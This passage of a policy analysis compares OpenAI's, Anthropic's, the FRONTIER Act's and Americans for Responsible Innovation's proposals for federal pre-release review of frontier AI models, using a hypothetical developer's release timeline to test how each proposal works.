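Under the plan, as in merger law, a company can go ahead if the government doesn't act before the deadline. But the FTC can still sue after a waiting period expires, while CAISI couldn't go to court even if it finished on time and found the model dangerous. The plan therefore risks repeating the failure of TSCA before 2016, when chemicals could go to market almost unexamined. In a critique that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest" and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

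Another of OpenAI's ideas would soften this. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that sold to the government would have a reason to wait for a late result.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test that can't block its products. It also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Writing for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that differing state rules would divert resources from safety, especially at small firms. That may be true, but a single federal standard would also save OpenAI money.

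The blueprint isn't a bill, and it depends on Congress strengthening CAISI. On June 25, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the bill hasn't been enacted.

### Anthropic: a power to block, as an option

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

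These developers would publish a system card with each materially more capable release, describing the model's abilities and test results. They would also publish a report every six months on the risks of all their models. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted documents, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review of the latest risk report.

Khan says Anthropic's plan and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, propose testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, with government power to block or reverse a release. The plan itself is more tentative. Anthropic believes there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers a range of options and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter.

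Under the option it describes, an agency could act in any of these cases:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator isn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to sue for these remedies rather than impose them based on its own assessment of the risk.

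An airliner can't carry passengers until officials certify it, but Anthropic's proposal sets no review period before release. Tarn AI could release a model in January, and the evaluator might not publish an opinion on it until after the June risk report. Congress passed the HSR Act because companies were closing mergers before officials could study them, and this delay would recreate that problem.

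Anthropic's proposal handles an overworked evaluator better than OpenAI's does. It would treat too little time for the evaluation as a violation, so Tarn would gain nothing by hiring an understaffed evaluator. But if the agency couldn't rely on its own judgment, a lenient evaluator could leave it powerless. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases.

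Anthropic has its own interests too. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the company filed in June to sell shares to the public, and on June 10 urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic already publishes system cards, so the disclosure requirement would add little work for it, while rivals that disclose less would have to do more. But it also proposes penalties that rise with global revenue, including its own. Its framework, like OpenAI's, is a proposal to lawmakers and not a bill.

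### The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only one of the four with statutory text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties increase with the developer's size:

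- **Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations** must publish a transparency report by the day of deployment and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verifier. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

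Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the old reading of TSCA more than the current law.

The bill would also fix a weakness in California's law. Developers could still redact their public reports, but they would have to send the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who might not see it until release day.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if only the developer's staff use it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, about 18 times what Tarn expected to gain each day from its new flagship, and willful violators could go to prison.

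The Secretary could issue an order without first going to court, as the EPA has been able to do since 2016. But the EPA must make a finding on every new chemical before production, whereas nobody in government has to examine a new model before release.

The verifiers are a weak point because developers choose and pay them, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, even if they negligently miss a danger. EPA assessors came under pressure to find fewer hazards, and a verifier that wants to keep its client would feel that pressure more directly. The bill does require the Commerce Department to set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of verifiers that break their obligations.

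Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports the act, was pushing in late August for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor as of September 17. The FRONTIER Act appears not to have had a floor vote since, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

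### Americans for Responsible Innovation: examiners and judges

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners oversee developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards. Examiners would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

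The group borrows this approach from the Federal Reserve, whose staff supervise the largest banks continuously instead of waiting for filings. It could suit a company like Tarn, which released four models in seven weeks, because examiners who already knew its systems wouldn't have to start over with each release.

Developers would also file a confidential quarterly report on how much of their AI research they had automated, and an update within four business days of a major change. Officials would learn from these filings about powerful internal systems that a notice before public release might not cover.

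In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court took too long to rule. This is close to merger law and the old TSCA, since the government would have to persuade a judge.

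The main risk is a shortage of specialists, as at the EPA. Continuous examination needs people who understand frontier models, and the government would be competing with developers to hire them. The group would let accredited private verifiers share the work if enough good ones emerged, but officials would always do some of it themselves.

Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't sell AI models, though it does campaign for regulation. Its blueprint isn't a bill either.

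### The reported Treasury plan

The Trump administration has also considered a body funded by the AI industry. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA.

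The idea already had support in the industry. Lawfare traces it from an April proposal, through a version Google published in June, to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's recommendations, though their companies, like Google, would have an interest in who wrote the tests.

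A 30-day review would resemble the first stage of merger review, but neither precedent lets filers both fund and help run the reviewer. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues from financial history that such reviewers can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Cato Institute points out that in finance, the SEC reviews the private body's rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. An AI version would need an agency that could tell when a test was too easy, and the SEC has little experience with frontier models.

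The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece supporting the plan, described it on September 3 as reportedly still under consideration. The administration doesn't appear to have adopted it, and the details are too uncertain to include in the comparison below.

### The four proposals side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
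|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public release of the "most capable" models; no figure given | Over 10^25 operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger developers | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training |
| Contents | The model and its safeguards, for testing | System cards, risk reports and outside reviews | Transparency report; for bigger developers, a framework, audits and verifier's reports | Safety framework, test results and quarterly reports on automated research |
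| Clock | A statutory deadline of unspecified length | None before release | None before release; orders last 45 and then 90 days | None before release; 72 hours to take an emergency order to court |
| If officials do nothing | Developer may release after the deadline | Developer may release | Developer may release | Developer may release, unless its own framework requires a halt |
| Confidentiality | Developer publishes CAISI's findings | Public reports with redactions; evaluator sees everything | Public reports with redactions; Commerce gets the full text | Framework public; research reports mostly confidential |
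| Sanctions | Unspecified penalties for breaking the rules; no power to block | Fines tied to revenue; possible bans on releases | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Unspecified penalties; emergency halts subject to a court |

In all four, silence means the developer may go ahead. None copies the current TSCA rule.

The triggers would miss some important models. Sedge Labs used 6 × 10^25 operations to train the model whose weights it plans to publish, which is below the thresholds proposed by the FRONTIER Act and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The model meets Anthropic's compute threshold, but Sedge is too small a company to be covered by Anthropic's proposal. Three of the four proposals would therefore exempt a dangerous and irreversible release, and OpenAI's might too. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both expect that a capability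 test will eventually be necessary. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem harder to fix, because it lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

### One model, two systems

Suppose Tarn has finished a new flagship model, Tarn 5, and plans to release it on day 31. Over the past three years, Tarn has had $5.5 billion in revenue and spent $11 billion on AI, so it counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act and must have a verifier. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give a deadline, so this example assumes 30 days.

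CAISI and Tarn's verifier are both short of staff and can't start testing until day 15. On day 20, Tarn 5 breaks into a simulated control system for a city's water supply, something no earlier model has done. The testers need two more weeks to find out whether the model's safeguards would stop a real attacker. Tarn's executives think they would, and keep to their schedule.

| Day | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
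|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn submits the model to CAISI | Tarn gives its verifier access, but could legally release the model today |
| 15 | CAISI starts testing | The verifier starts testing |
| 20 | CAISI sees the break-in and recommends restricting the model's hacking abilities | The verifier sees the break-in but hasn't yet decided how serious the risk is |
| 30 | CAISI's deadline passes | No deadline |
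| 31 | Tarn releases the model without penalty | Tarn releases the model with a transparency report |
| 34 | CAISI finds that the safeguards fail; Tarn may ignore its advice | The verifier finds that the safeguards fail and that the risk is imminent |
| 37 | No further step | Last day for the verifier to tell the Secretary of Commerce |
| 38 | No further step | The Secretary orders Tarn to suspend the model |

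Under both systems, the public gets a dangerous model on day 31 because testing started late. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can order it off the market on day 38, whereas CAISI can only publish its advice or hope that Tarn follows it. If Tarn 5 had been an open-weight model, the Secretary's order would have come too late to have much effect.

The FRONTIER Act could also have allowed an earlier response. If the verifier had decided on day 20 that the risk was imminent, it would have had to tell the Secretary by day 23, leaving eight days to issue an order before release. But the 72-hour deadline starts with the verifier's decision, not the alarming test result, so a cautious or overworked verifier might not decide before the release date.

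If the verifier thought the risk was serious but not imminent, it would have until day 41 to send a report to Tarn and the Commerce Department. Tarn would reply by day 48, the verifier would give an opinion on the reply by day 55, and Tarn would send that opinion to the department by day 62. Customers could use Tarn 5 throughout, because emergency orders require an imminent risk.

After the order on day 38, Tarn has until day 48 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come as late as day 78. The provisional order lapses on day 83, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. If a shortage of staff delayed the hearing and the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary couldn't issue a final order or another provisional one on the same facts, so here too Tarn could release the model.

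### Would review help China?

A delay could give Chinese developers time to catch up, and it could keep new tools from the people who defend hospitals and power stations. Lehane argues that trusted defenders need these tools quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers.

The objection has little force against the three proposals without a waiting period. It is stronger against OpenAI's, but a fixed wait limits how much of its lead a developer can lose. If a developer were six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a 30-day wait would still let it release a model five months before they could match it. During the wait, it could use the model for its own research, and the law could let it give defenders early access. Reviewing open weights before release might even protect an American lead, since Chinese companies can download them too.

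### Would it protect the biggest developers?

Khan warns that audits and tests before release could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. That would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for them.

The spending thresholds address much of this concern. The FRONTIER Act classifies a company as large only after it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If yearly audits cost $5 million each, three years of audits would add 1.5% to that spending. Small developers that publish model weights are harder to protect from these costs, because exempting them would also exempt Sedge.

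Incumbents could gain more from influence over the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure automated AI research, and the Treasury plan would rely on industry funding. Officials need the developers' expertise, but they could publish the methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final decision themselves.

### Could officials use it for political leverage?

A notice law could let officials punish a company they disliked or demand favors from it, though they already have ways to do this without one. In June, the administration used export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to a Mythos model, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request, and both companies considered the measures excessive for the risk, according to 杨's summary of Bloomberg's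 reporting, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its blueprint that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases using unspecified criteria.

These cases show that companies may not be free to release their models even without a law. They don't prove a political motive, and the models may have been dangerous. Still, a law with public criteria and quick access to a judge could give companies more protection than they have now.

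The FRONTIER Act partly guards against political pressure. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as trade policy. The bill also keeps most challenges to a provisional order out of court until a final order replaces it. By then, Tarn might have lost 45 days of extra revenue from its flagship, or about $25 million. The 72-hour rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation is a better safeguard, though it would require officials to prepare a technical case for a judge in three days.

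### What if nobody can measure the danger?

Khan points out that no accepted tests exist for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

Congress could begin with cyber and biological dangers, which developers already test for, and collect evidence on other dangers before setting limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers report the share of their computing used for autonomous research and how much of the output a person checks. Officials can compare those figures over time without first agreeing on what level is dangerous.

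Missing tests are a bigger problem if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, as Khan fears. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish their first federal safety framework but does not delay its limits on state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations, so companies and states could go to court over whether existing laws survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid the gap by letting federal compliance replace a state duty only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.
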